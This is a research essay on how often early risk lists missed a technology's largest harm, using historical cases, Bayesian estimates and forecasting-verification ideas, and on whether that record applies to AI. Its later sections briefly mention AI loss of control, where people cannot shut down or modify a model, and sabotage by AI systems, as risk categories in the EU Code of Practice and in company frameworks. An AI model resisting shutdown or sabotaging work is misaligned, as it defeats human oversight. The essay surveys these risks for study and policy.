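None of these applies only to diffuse harms, but immediate interest affects accidents and diffuse harms differently. The owner of a mill that might burn down next month has an immediate interest in checking the wiring. The damage from a diffuse harm comes decades after the profit, usually to someone else. Error matters too. Earlier refrigerants had poisoned people when they leaked, so testers checked whether the new ones would be safe if they leaked.

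Merton's last cause, the self-defeating prediction, complicates any count of old predictions, because a warning that people act on may prevent the harm it predicted.

### Accidents nobody imagined

Acute harms can also take experts by surprise. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 resulted from four failures, three of which had happened before. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that such accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In these systems, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and one failure sets off the next before anyone can intervene. Checking every combination of failures is impractical, because a machine with 1,000 parts has about 41 billion possible combinations of four failures.

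However, people who fail to imagine a sequence of failures may still foresee the harm it could cause. Nobody had predicted the exact sequence at Three Mile Island, but reactor designers knew that a damaged core could release radiation, and they had put the reactor inside a strong containment building, which kept most of the radiation in. No precaution against refrigerator leaks would have protected the ozone layer in the same way. Overlooking a sequence of failures makes the estimated likelihood of a disaster too low, but risk assessors can still consider its consequences unless they have overlooked the harm itself.

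Perrow's theory is better at explaining accidents than at predicting them. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he suggested that the year-2000 bug "could be the quintessential Normal Accident" (quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018). Very little went wrong, though this was partly because of repairs.

At least six of Kates's nine examples of major surprises were acute, including Three Mile Island, the Bhopal gas leak, suicide truck bombs and the poisoning of Tylenol painkillers. Kates thought surprises like these came about twice a year worldwide. His examples look like better evidence against the idea that people mostly miss diffuse harms, but such a collection can include only harms that somebody has noticed, which favours acute ones. Also, some risk assessors had allowed for an accident like Three Mile Island, though it surprised the public and most scientists.

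### Diffuse harms that people saw coming

In his Nobel lecture in December 1945, only a few years after mass production of penicillin began, Alexander Fleming warned that people who took too little of it could breed resistant bacteria. Resistant infections directly killed about 1.27 million people in 2019, according to an estimate in *The Lancet*. Fleming could see the danger early because bacteria multiply so quickly that resistance develops in a laboratory dish.

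Any cancers caused by low doses of radiation are also hard to detect. A comparison of two matched groups of 100,000 people could reveal the 5% rise in cancer expected from 100 millisieverts, according to *Importance of engaging in dialogue with the population after a nuclear accident*. Detecting the effect of 10 millisieverts, about two years of average exposure in Belgium, would require more than 5 million people, according to *Health Risk and Biological Effects of Cardiac Ionising Imaging*. Safety rules still assume that such doses cause some cancers, because researchers can extrapolate from people who received much higher doses, such as atomic bomb survivors.

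So a harm can be almost impossible to measure and still be on the risk list, and this is much more likely if the harm also exists in a fast or concentrated form. Lead had poisoned workers for centuries before anyone put it in petrol, whereas ozone depletion had no concentrated form that could have given a similar warning. The pattern isn't reliable, though. London's deadly fogs were a concentrated form of coal pollution, yet the early risk list for electricity didn't include power station smoke.

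### Counting the cases

No systematic study seems to have compared how often people foresaw acute and diffuse harms. The closest is probably *The nature of technological hazard*, in which Hohenemser, Kates and Slovic (1983) rated 93 hazards on measures such as the delay before the harm appears and the number of people at risk, but not on whether anyone had predicted the harm.

That leaves the historical cases. These are the shares of harms that were on the risk list by the end of introduction:

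| Technologies | Acute harms listed | Diffuse harms listed |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, cars and chlorofluorocarbons | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| The internet and social media | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Total | 6 of 10 | 5 of 12 |

The count treats leaded petrol as a separate product, includes warming only once and leaves out nuisances such as dust. It also leaves out language models because their introduction period isn't over. Fraud counts as acute because each victim is identifiable, though this is debatable.

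The totals are weak evidence. If the kind of harm made no difference, a gap at least this large in the expected direction would still appear about a third of the time. Even in the top row, where the gap is much wider, the chance is about 12%. The harms also aren't independent or randomly chosen. But the table omits any diffuse harm that nobody has noticed yet, so the true share of diffuse harms that people missed may be higher.

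The pattern comes entirely from the older, physical technologies. That makes some sense, because delay and build-up matter most for substances that collect in the air or the body. Critics of new media tend to warn about effects on society, and some of those warnings are right. The acute harms of the internet that were missed mostly depended on members of the public joining a network that was still closed to them in 1979.

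The calculations about scale, build-up and detection are therefore much stronger evidence than the count of cases. They show that diffuse harms are harder to detect, but not how much more often people fail to predict them. A researcher could estimate this difference better by finding the earliest warning for each of the 93 hazards that Hohenemser and colleagues rated.

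## How often the largest harm was missing from the list

Five technologies have been in use long enough to score. Language models have not.

| Technology | Dominant harm | End of introduction | Mass use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Deaths from coal-fired power stations | stated but unlisted (1892) | stated but unlisted (1925) |
| Automobile | Crash deaths | listed (1901) | listed (1925) |
| Chlorofluorocarbons | Ozone depletion | unstated (1940) | unstated (1950) |
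| Internet | Online fraud | unstated (1979) | listed (2001) |
| Social media | Disputed, perhaps mental illness in adolescents | listed (2013) | listed (2011) |

The dispute over social media hardly matters here, because nearly all the candidates for its dominant harm score as listed at both dates.

A strict count of misses includes every harm not classed as "listed", while a loose count includes only the harms that nobody is known to have described. A single description by an obscure author is therefore enough to keep a harm out of the loose count.

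| Dominant harms missed | End of introduction | Mass use |
|---|---|---|
| Strict count | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Loose count | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The strict count at the end of the introduction period is the most useful one for risk assessment. Assessors can't include a danger they have never heard of, even if someone has described it in a journal they don't read. The later date overstates how much forecasters foresaw, though, since fraud was on the list by 2001 partly because it was already happening.

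Of the three misses, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the most certain. The European Environment Agency looked for early warnings in its first volume of case histories and traced those about radiation back to 1896. It found no clear signal about CFCs before 1974, though it allowed that people might have missed earlier clues. The internet is the least certain miss, because dating its introduction from 1989 would make fraud a listed harm and reduce the strict count to two of five.

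### What five cases can establish

Suppose that new technologies have some underlying miss rate, and that each of the five cases is an independent draw from it. After k misses in n cases, a standard estimate of that rate is the distribution

Beta(k + 0.5, n − k + 0.5)

which has a mean of (k + 0.5)/(n + 1). The two halves come from the Jeffreys prior, a conventional starting assumption for someone who knows nothing about the rate. It works as if half a miss and half a hit had already happened. Before any real cases come in, the expected rate is therefore 50%, with more weight on rates near 0% and 100% than on those in the middle. The prior counts for only as much as one case, so it soon stops mattering as cases accumulate.

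| Misses | Mean | 95% interval | Which count gives this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 25% | 2–63% | loose, at mass use |
| 2 of 5 | 42% | 9–79% | loose, at introduction; strict, at mass use |
| 3 of 5 | 58% | 21–91% | strict, at introduction |
| 4 of 5 | 75% | 37–98% | strict, at introduction, if warming becomes the dominant harm of electricity and cars |

The best estimate is that the largest harm was missing from the risk list a little more than half the time, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 90%. There is about a one in three chance that it is below 50%. The intervals are so wide that one historian could find a single miss and another could find four, and both results would fit a true rate of 50%.

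Five cases can still rule out a very low rate. If people missed the dominant harm of only one technology in ten, a random sample of five would include three or more misses about 1% of the time.

The choice of prior makes little difference. A flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, gives a mean of 57% and an interval of 22% to 88%. The usual textbook formula does worse, giving an interval of 17% to 103% for three misses in five. Brown, Cai and DasGupta call that formula "just too risky" and recommend three replacements. One is the Jeffreys interval, which they found contains the true value about as often as it should on average, even in quite small samples.

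### Fourteen harms instead of five

Counting the two or three largest harms of each technology gives more data. Leaded petrol again counts as a separate product, and smog represents traffic pollution in general. This count excludes warming from carbon dioxide for now.

| Technology | Harms counted | Missed at introduction (strict) | Missed at mass use (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | power station pollution, fires, shocks | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
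| Automobile | crashes, smog, lead | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| CFCs | ozone depletion, warming | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Internet | fraud, child sexual abuse material, surveillance | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Social media | mental illness, incitement, scams | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | | 6 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

According to Brown and colleagues' table, six misses in 14 give a mean of 43% and an interval of 20% to 68%. Four misses in 14 give a mean of 30% and an interval of about 10% to 55%. The loose counts are five and three misses, which give means of 37% and 23%.

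These intervals are too narrow, because harms of the same technology aren't independent. People missed both harms of CFCs because nobody asked where the gas went. If the 14 harms are only as informative as seven independent ones, the first result amounts to about three misses in seven, and the interval widens to between 14% and 77%.

At introduction, people missed three of the five dominant harms but only three of the nine lesser ones. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about a third of the time, so it may not reflect a real pattern. But it is plausible that a technology's largest harm would tend to be one that people missed, because they worked to reduce the harms they had listed.

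### Harms that people foresaw and then prevented

Electricity is the clearest example. Americans now use roughly 20 times as much electricity per person as they did in 1920. Metropolitan Life recorded the death rate from electric shocks in the 1910s. If that rate had risen in proportion to use, shocks would now kill about 60,000 Americans a year, more than the 43,000 a year that coal particles killed up to 2007.

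That figure is surely too high, because a house with ten times as many appliances isn't ten times as dangerous. But it shows that shocks might have rivalled pollution as the dominant harm if insurers and engineers had ignored the danger. The largest harm would then have been on the list, so electricity counts as a miss partly because people foresaw the danger of shocks and reduced it.

*Managing Technological Hazards* describes a similar effect on the public, arguing that success in managing hazards makes the remaining ones more surprising. The poisoning of Tylenol capsules shocked Americans more because they were used to pure food and drugs.

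Prevention can also remove whole technologies from the count, because if people foresee a danger clearly enough to abandon a product, it never reaches mass use or appears in a history like this one. Both effects make the measured miss rate overstate how often people fail to foresee harm. They matter less to someone who wants to know what will do the most damage despite precautions, because that person needs the miss rate for the harms that remain.

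### Other biases in the sample

Surprising harms make technologies famous, so choosing famous technologies also raises the measured rate at which the largest harm was missing from the list. Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases selected without regard to their outcome, and the conclusions changed every time.

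This bias could be large. Suppose people miss the largest harm of 30% of technologies, and a miss makes a technology three times as likely to become a standard example. Out of 100 technologies, 30 would be misses and 70 would be hits. Weighting the misses by three gives a ratio of 90 to 70, so misses would make up 90/160, or 56%, of the standard examples, which is close to the estimate from the five cases.

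But fame probably biased this sample less, because electricity, the automobile and the internet would appear in almost any history of modern technology, however their harms had turned out. Only CFCs and social media were included because they come up in arguments about foresight. Dropping them removes one miss and one hit, leaving two misses in three cases. The estimated miss rate then has a mean of 63% and a very wide interval of 18% to 96%.

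Carbon dioxide could instead raise the estimate. If warming eventually does more damage than coal smoke and road crashes, it will be the largest harm of both electricity and the car. Nobody had listed it for either technology by the end of introduction, so the strict count would rise to four misses in five. But that would count the same failure twice. Counting it once gives three misses in four, with a mean of 70%. Among the larger set of harms, adding warming once gives seven misses in 15, and adding it twice gives eight in 16.

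Other harms may not have appeared yet, especially for the internet and social media. If a technology's largest harm turns out to be one that nobody has noticed even now, it cannot have been on an early list, and a hit will become a miss. This suggests that the measured rate of misses is too low. However, some harms that have yet to occur could already be on an early list. If a months-long blackout killed more people than coal ever did, the dominant harm of electricity would be dependence on the grid, which was unstated in 1892 but listed by 1925.

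The miss rate also looks too low because it is easy to find someone in the archives who predicted the harm, and digital archives have made this much easier. A historian can now search hundreds of thousands of publications for a phrase without knowing in advance which ones might contain it, a practice Putnam (2014) calls "term-fishing" in *The Transnational and the Text-Searchable*.

Manuel (2021) points out in *Technical Literature and the Text-Searchable* that text search loses the context historians got from leafing through whole volumes of an engineering journal, where they learned what else engineers were discussing. A search result shows that a warning exists but not how prominent it was, so it is easy to mistake a stray remark for an entry on the risk list.

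Searches can also miss relevant documents. Manuel notes that scanning software has mostly worked on print, so handwritten letters and diaries are hard to search, and that digital records are sparse outside the West. A search also fails if the author used different words. A chemist in 1935 who worried about the upper atmosphere would not have written "ozone depletion". These gaps affect the loose count most, because one forgotten letter could turn an unstated harm into a stated one, while only a much more prominent document could change the strict count.

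These biases push the estimate in opposite directions but don't fully cancel. Dividing the odds by three to correct for fame would lower the strict estimate from 58% to about 32%, while treating warming as the largest harm of electricity and cars would raise it to 75%. Both results are well within the interval expected from chance alone, so the small number of cases creates more uncertainty than any one of these biases.

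### Sergeant Finley's tornadoes

A count of misses can't show whether the people who made the lists had any skill. Weather forecasters learned this in 1884, when John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, announced the results of three months of tornado predictions. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, reproduce the figures:

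| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley predicted a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley predicted no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

More than 96% of Finley's predictions were correct, but critics quickly pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have scored 98%. Finley still had some skill, because 28 of his 100 tornado warnings came true, about 15 times as many as expected from random guessing.

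Finley predicted 28 of the 51 real tornadoes, a hit rate of 55%. Checking whether a dominant harm was on the risk list is the equivalent of measuring the hit rate. But someone who predicted a tornado every time would have had a hit rate of 100% and 2,752 false alarms. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide written by meteorologists, warns that forecasters can raise their hit rate just by predicting the event more often. It recommends reporting the hit rate together with the share of warnings that were false, which was 72% for Finley.

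Risk lists have the same weakness. If a technology could plausibly do 100 kinds of harm, and critics chose 42 of them at random, the largest would be on their list 42% of the time. The strict count also implies an average hit rate of 42%. That rate would be impressive if the lists had five entries each, but no better than chance if they had 42.

Nobody has counted all the entries on the five risk lists or checked what became of each one. The lists did include false alarms, such as the fear that rich motorists would spread socialist feeling and the long blackouts that some people expected in 2000. The two obvious sources can't show how common such false alarms were, because Wise graded predictions of all kinds, not just warnings, and Hansen and Tickner sorted 88 warnings that critics had picked out to attack as false alarms.

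Weather forecasters often use the Peirce skill score, which subtracts the share of quiet occasions that drew a false alarm from the hit rate. For Finley this is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.52, and a forecaster who always gives the same answer scores zero. It can't be used on risk lists, because nobody can count all the harms that people didn't predict and that didn't happen. The threat score avoids this by leaving them out:

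threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

Finley's score was 28/123, or 23%. Ebert and Milne consider scores of this type useful only when the number of correct "no" predictions is unknown or not clearly defined. Risk lists meet that condition.

A false alarm usually matters less than a miss. JWGFVR gives the example of airport fog, which forecasters may be right to predict too often because unexpected fog is so costly. A long risk list can be worthwhile for the same reason. But somebody has to investigate each entry, and a list of every conceivable harm doesn't show them where to start.

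### A better study

The first improvement would be to choose the technologies by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out. One option is to start with inventions that people of the time expected to matter. For example, the American government's 1937 report named thirteen inventions for immediate study before anyone knew what harm they would do. A study could combine several such lists and keep every invention that later reached half of the households in the leading country.

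Drawing a handful of technologies at random would not be enough. Seawright and Gerring (2008) warn in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* that random choice causes serious problems of its own in very small samples. If half of all technologies were physical products and half were media, a random sample of five would include at least four of the same kind 37.5% of the time. It would be safer to divide the technologies into groups first, perhaps by type and decade, and draw some from each.

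The sample also needs to be much larger than five. With 15 misses in 30 cases, the Jeffreys interval would still run from 33% to 67%. Narrowing it to ten points on either side of 50% would take about 100 cases, and there aren't that many general-purpose technologies. *Economic Transformations* (Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, 2005) lists only 24 in all of history, beginning with the domestication of plants. A large study would therefore have to include narrower products, such as refrigerants and painkillers, and then check whether general-purpose technologies differ from them.

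For each technology, one team would compile the risk list before anyone looked at the outcome. The team would read complete runs of publications chosen in advance, such as insurers' rules, factory inspectors' reports and two or three newspapers, and record every danger mentioned and how prominently it appeared. The list would then include dangers that never materialized as well as those that did, and it would be harder to treat a passing remark as a warning. The readers would still know some history, which could affect how they interpret vague sentences. Fixing the sources and the wording of the rules for recording dangers beforehand would reduce this effect.

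A second team would rank the actual harms from present-day evidence without seeing the list. Several people would then independently decide whether each dominant harm was on the list. They should publish how often they agreed, corrected for chance, because two scorers who each randomly marked 60% of cases as misses would still agree 52% of the time. The teams should settle the start dates before scoring.

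## Whether the historical record applies to AI

The estimate that people miss a technology's largest harm a little more than half the time is based on five technologies, none of them AI. Several writers think AI is similar enough for the comparison. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) argues that AI is "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. *Engines of Power*, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's study of how general-purpose technologies change armies, uses electricity as a model for AI. It argues that such effects are broad and delayed, and come partly through the industries that supply the armies. If AI follows that pattern, its largest effects will be late and indirect, the kind that early risk lists have been worst at predicting.

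Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, also expects AI to be another general-purpose technology. But he thinks the Industrial Revolution would be a better comparison if machines eventually replaced most human labour, and five later inventions would be a poor guide to such a change.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, object to such analogies altogether. They argue that treating AI as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure produces overlapping and often contradictory rules. That is a good reason not to copy electricity laws for AI, but applying the miss rate from past technologies requires much less similarity. The rate carries over if the people listing AI's dangers make the same kinds of mistakes as their predecessors, even if the technologies have nothing in common.

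### Warnings before the product

The mathematician Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine with the wrong purpose might act too fast for anyone to stop it. Both warnings came at least sixty years before OpenAI sold access to GPT-3. By contrast, the first known warning that chlorofluorocarbons could damage the ozone layer came more than forty years after they went on sale.

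If people lose control of AI, as Turing and Wiener warned, and that turns out to be its dominant harm, AI will be the best-foreseen technology in the comparison. But their warnings would not have led anyone to act against romance scams or sexual deepfakes.

A stronger reason to expect fewer missed harms is that companies, universities and governments now pay people, probably thousands, to look for AI's dangers. In 1930, hardly anyone had the job of finding out where refrigerant gases went. But extra people help most if they look for different dangers, and many of these specialists read the same reports.

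AI companies can also see how people use their products. OpenAI could estimate how many of its users showed signs of suicidal intent in a given week, whereas no power company in 1890 could count the people breathing its smoke. But a chat log ends when the conversation does, so it seldom shows whether the user later died, lost money or got better. When people run downloadable models on their own computers, the developer sees nothing. Facebook kept detailed logs too, but rarely shared them with outside researchers.

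### Asking a language model what could go wrong

Developers can now use tools that help them imagine harms. *AHA!*, an early one, uses a language model to write examples of how a planned AI system might hurt different groups of people. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that works while a developer is still trying out prompts. It shows reports of similar incidents and suggests possible uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit. In a study with 42 people who build AI prototypes, using the tool improved their ability to anticipate harms on their own.

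In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built a system that matches a new product with past failures. It draws on 2,034 incidents and compares features such as the type of technology, field of use and intended users. For an email marketing product, it found a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler system that compared only the wording of the descriptions instead suggested a case in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous physical challenge.

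GPT-4o picked the new system's choice in 86% of 246 comparisons. The system had been trained on GPT-4o's relevance scores, so part of this result may only show that it learned to match GPT-4o's judgments. However, a human rater agreed with GPT-4o in 86% of a sample of 50.

Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people to plan a risk assessment, use the system and then revise their plans. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness. However, the study had no control group, and nobody else graded the plans. People who spend up to two hours on a risk assessment would probably prefer their revised plan even if they hadn't used the system.

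These studies show that the tools help people think of more possible harms, but not that they help people find the harm that will matter most. A tool that starts from past incidents is good at identifying known dangers in a new product. In 1930, such a tool for refrigerants would have turned up many leaks but not damage to the ozone layer. A language model can go beyond its examples, but none of these studies checked its suggestions against harms that appeared later.

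### The bots that beat the forecasters

AI has become very good at putting probabilities on future events, which is another part of the job. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time.

In a separate comparison, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

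The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar view in July 2026. ForecastBench compares AI with elite human forecasters, and part of the test shows the forecaster a current market price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. This matters for unforeseen harms because a danger that nobody has described has no market price.

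All these contests give forecasters the questions to answer. In the spring, for example, one included a question about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A chemist in 1930 would have had to think of asking about the ozone layer, which was harder than estimating the probability of harm.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Thinking of a harm that isn't on any list is also an open-ended task, so winning the Metaculus Cup is weak evidence that AI can do it. AI has improved so quickly that this could soon change.

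### From four months to thirty years

Metaculus (2026) runs each season of the Cup for about four months, which is too short to test forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose one harm has a 1% chance of happening each year and another has a 0.1% chance. Over T years, the chance that a harm with yearly probability p happens at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

Over thirty years this gives a 26% chance of the first harm and a 3% chance of the second, a difference that matters to anyone planning for them. Over four months the chances are about 0.33% and 0.03%. A season with 300 such questions would average only one event at the higher rate. The chance of no events would be 37% at the higher rate and 90% at the lower rate, so a season with no events would be only weak evidence about which forecaster was right.

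Testing long-range forecasting skill directly takes at least ten years, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few such tests. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on this question, but not on a similar one about changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over longer time horizons on the border question.

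So some long-range forecasting is possible, at least for slow developments with well-understood causes. But Tetlock and colleagues chose such subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they admit that the samples were small and the schedule was rushed. The forecasters also received a list of countries, so they had to estimate probabilities but didn't have to identify the risks themselves.

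A different problem appears when growth accelerates and then reverses. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave language models the start of a series and asked for a range of forecasts. On American measles records from 1928 to 1962, more capable models did better two weeks ahead but worse from about twelve weeks on. They extended the early growth too far and set the upper end of the range much too high. In an artificial series that grew steadily before the trend broke, the more capable models did better even at long range.

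Claude Opus 4.6's forecast of Brazil's late-1980s inflation mentioned that a currency reform might end it, but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. The models were usually given only unlabelled numbers. Naming the country and the start date corrected the error for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation.

Many harms rise quickly until people respond to them, so AI forecasters might overstate a danger that is already growing. But forecasters have underestimated the progress of AI itself. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, during 2026. AI had solved one by November. Forecasters who underestimate AI's future abilities will probably overlook harms that depend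 on those abilities.

### Half of adults in five years

Language models reached mass use faster than any technology in the comparison:

| Technology | First sold or opened | Mass use | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 1925 | 43 |
| Automobile | 1891 | 1925 | 34 |
| Internet | 1969 | 2001 | 32 |
| Chlorofluorocarbons | about 1930 | about 1950 | 20 |
| Social media | 2003 | 2011 | 8 |
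| Language models | 2020 | 2025 | 5 |

(Counting the internet from 1989 gives 12 years.) Suppose a harm takes ten years to appear in the first people exposed to it. With electricity, researchers could have seen it in 1892, 33 years before half of American homes were connected. With language models, they would see it in 2030, five years after half of adults had started using them. By then, researchers would also have trouble finding a comparison group of similar people who had never used AI.

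Kapoor and colleagues would say that this table measures the wrong thing, because an office worker can try a chatbot without the office being reorganised. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects. If they are right, harms that depend on firms, courts or hospitals changing how they work will arrive slowly enough for someone to notice. The argument is much weaker for fraud and emotional dependence, because a scammer or a lonely teenager can use AI without waiting for an organisation to change.

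AI also changes after people start using it. Tang and colleagues classified 1% of the products in their collection up to October 2024, and 18% of those added by June 2026, as autonomous agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Someone carefully listing AI's risks in early 2024 might have written little about them. The nearest historical parallel is the move of chlorofluorocarbons from refrigerators into spray cans, but that took more than a decade.

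Some people also want to use AI to do harm, and they change their methods when a company blocks them, whereas coal smoke did not change in response to scrubbers. A list of AI's dangers therefore goes out of date partly because people act on it. This isn't unique to AI, since computer criminals also adapted, and deliberate misuse was an early concern about both computers and AI. The range of things AI can do probably matters more. An assessor in 1930 could have quickly listed every use of a refrigerant, but nobody can do that for a program that writes text, code and instructions.

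### A list that names everything

So many people write about AI that almost any harm will appear on some list. A team that picked 20 of the 967 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository at random to investigate would have about a 2% chance of including any particular one, but that harm would still count as "listed" under the scoring rule.

This objection is largely right. AI will probably have a lower miss rate than the older technologies under the strict count, partly because the lists of possible harms are longer. But a long list still has some value, because once somebody has written a danger down, others can look for evidence of it. Nobody could do that for the ozone layer before 1974.

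The order of the list therefore matters more for AI than it did for electricity, and it may reflect how dramatic the harms are more than how much damage they would do. Butterick, a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight AI copyright cases, complains in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that media predictions of an AI catastrophe are rooted in science fiction, such as rogue programs that design a supervirus, and do little to suggest realistic policies. Newspapers do favour such stories, but specialists' lists, such as the MIT repository, are broader. A dramatic scenario may also deserve to rank first, because a small chance of a very large disaster can outweigh a common nuisance.

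### What if the warnings are false alarms?

Some predicted harms of AI will probably never happen. For example, there may be no sudden mass unemployment if organisations adapt as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues expect.

Many of the most serious warnings can't yet count as false alarms, because they have no date. Turing did not say when machines would take control, so the fact that they haven't done so in 75 years does not refute him. The warning would be easier to test if those who repeat it said what they expected to see by a given year.

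The historical miss rate would still be relevant if many warnings about AI were false alarms, because a list of predicted harms can include false alarms and also omit real harms. In the late 1990s, people prepared for long blackouts that never came, while online fraud was growing into the internet's largest harm. If most of today's warnings prove false, the total danger may be smaller than people fear, but the largest remaining harm could still be one that nobody is studying. Investigating false alarms also takes time that people could spend looking for that harm.

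### Differences that researchers could measure

The simplest measure is the time between the first specific warning and the first victims. For fake video calls, this was about six years, from the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI to the theft from Arup. For sexual deepfakes, it was negative because there were victims before the first specific warning. Researchers could calculate this interval for dozens of harms from AI and older technologies to see whether warnings about AI do come earlier.

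Researchers could also test how well people rank harms. Several groups could publish lists of harms now, ranked by expected deaths or losses, and someone could score them in 2030, when the introduction period of language models ends. Scoring a simple ranking by last year's reported losses as well would show whether the experts' rankings are more accurate.

Tools for imagining harms need a trial in which developers are randomly assigned to work with or without the tool for the same length of time. Judges who don't know who used it would then compare each developer's list of possible harms with the harms that appeared later. Testing on past harms is faster, but the language model's training data must not include information about them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the period between the end of a model's training data and the present is shrinking, which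 leaves few events to test on.

One way around this would be to train a model only on text published before 1930. Researchers could give it a description of the new refrigerant and the amount that factories would eventually make, then ask what might go wrong. They would have to make sure no later text got into the training data. They would also have to count every danger the model listed, because a list of a thousand might include damage to the ozone layer by chance.

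## How complete today's AI risk scenarios are likely to be

Companies and regulators have to assess AI before such experiments produce results. They already do this with sets of risk scenarios, some of which have legal backing in the European Union.

### Four risks that companies must assess

The EU's AI Act obliges companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the rules. Companies that follow the Code must assess four risks, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out in full:

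- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Companies must also look for other risks. The Code lists many examples, including risks to public mental health, the environment and economic security, and the concentration of power. This makes the Code, as written, the broadest of the main scenario sets. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced models, so a company could leave out emotional dependence on the grounds that people also get attached to older chatbots.

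The companies' own frameworks are narrower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four categories: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, and one for the automation of research. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, groups the risks under eight headings.

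| Risk | EU Code (required) | OpenAI | Anthropic | International report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cyberattacks | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Loss of control or sabotage | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| Mass manipulation | yes | no | no | yes |
| Fraud and other crime | no | no | no | yes |
| Unreliable AI | no | no | no | yes |
| Effects on jobs | no | no | no | yes |
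| Loss of human autonomy | no | no | no | yes |

Both companies fill the gaps in the first four rows with separate documents about their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* each describe a framework that covers all four risks the Code requires companies to address.

### Where the diffuse harms are

Diffuse harms appear mainly in the least binding parts of these sets. The international report covers effects on jobs and human autonomy but makes no policy recommendations, and the Code mentions public mental health only as an example. Suicide and fraud, the leading candidates for the largest harm language models have done so far, are not among the Code's four required risks or in either company's main framework.

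This is partly deliberate, because the companies wrote these frameworks for catastrophes. OpenAI's framework covers only harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But its other criteria also favour sudden disasters. The company tracks a danger only if there is a plausible path to severe harm, tests can measure the relevant ability, and people could not have done the same damage with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be either felt immediately or impossible to remedy.

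That last requirement would have kept car crashes on a list of the car's dangers, but it would probably have excluded smoke from power stations, because the smoke did much of its damage over years and scrubbers could remove the sulphur. It would also have excluded leaded petrol, since refineries could leave out the lead. Ozone depletion would have failed the first requirement until Molina and Rowland's paper in 1974. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria, and now deals with it through rules on how people may use its products.

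Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) defends a short list of risks because the company thinks concentrating on a few produces better safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin". Other Anthropic teams study self-harm, delusions and the effects of AI on jobs. One criterion for the list gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have historically been rare or done little damage, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. This is sensible for attacks, but it could lead an assessor to miss a harm without precedent. Another criterion favours threats that give little early warning, which could bring diffuse harms onto the list.

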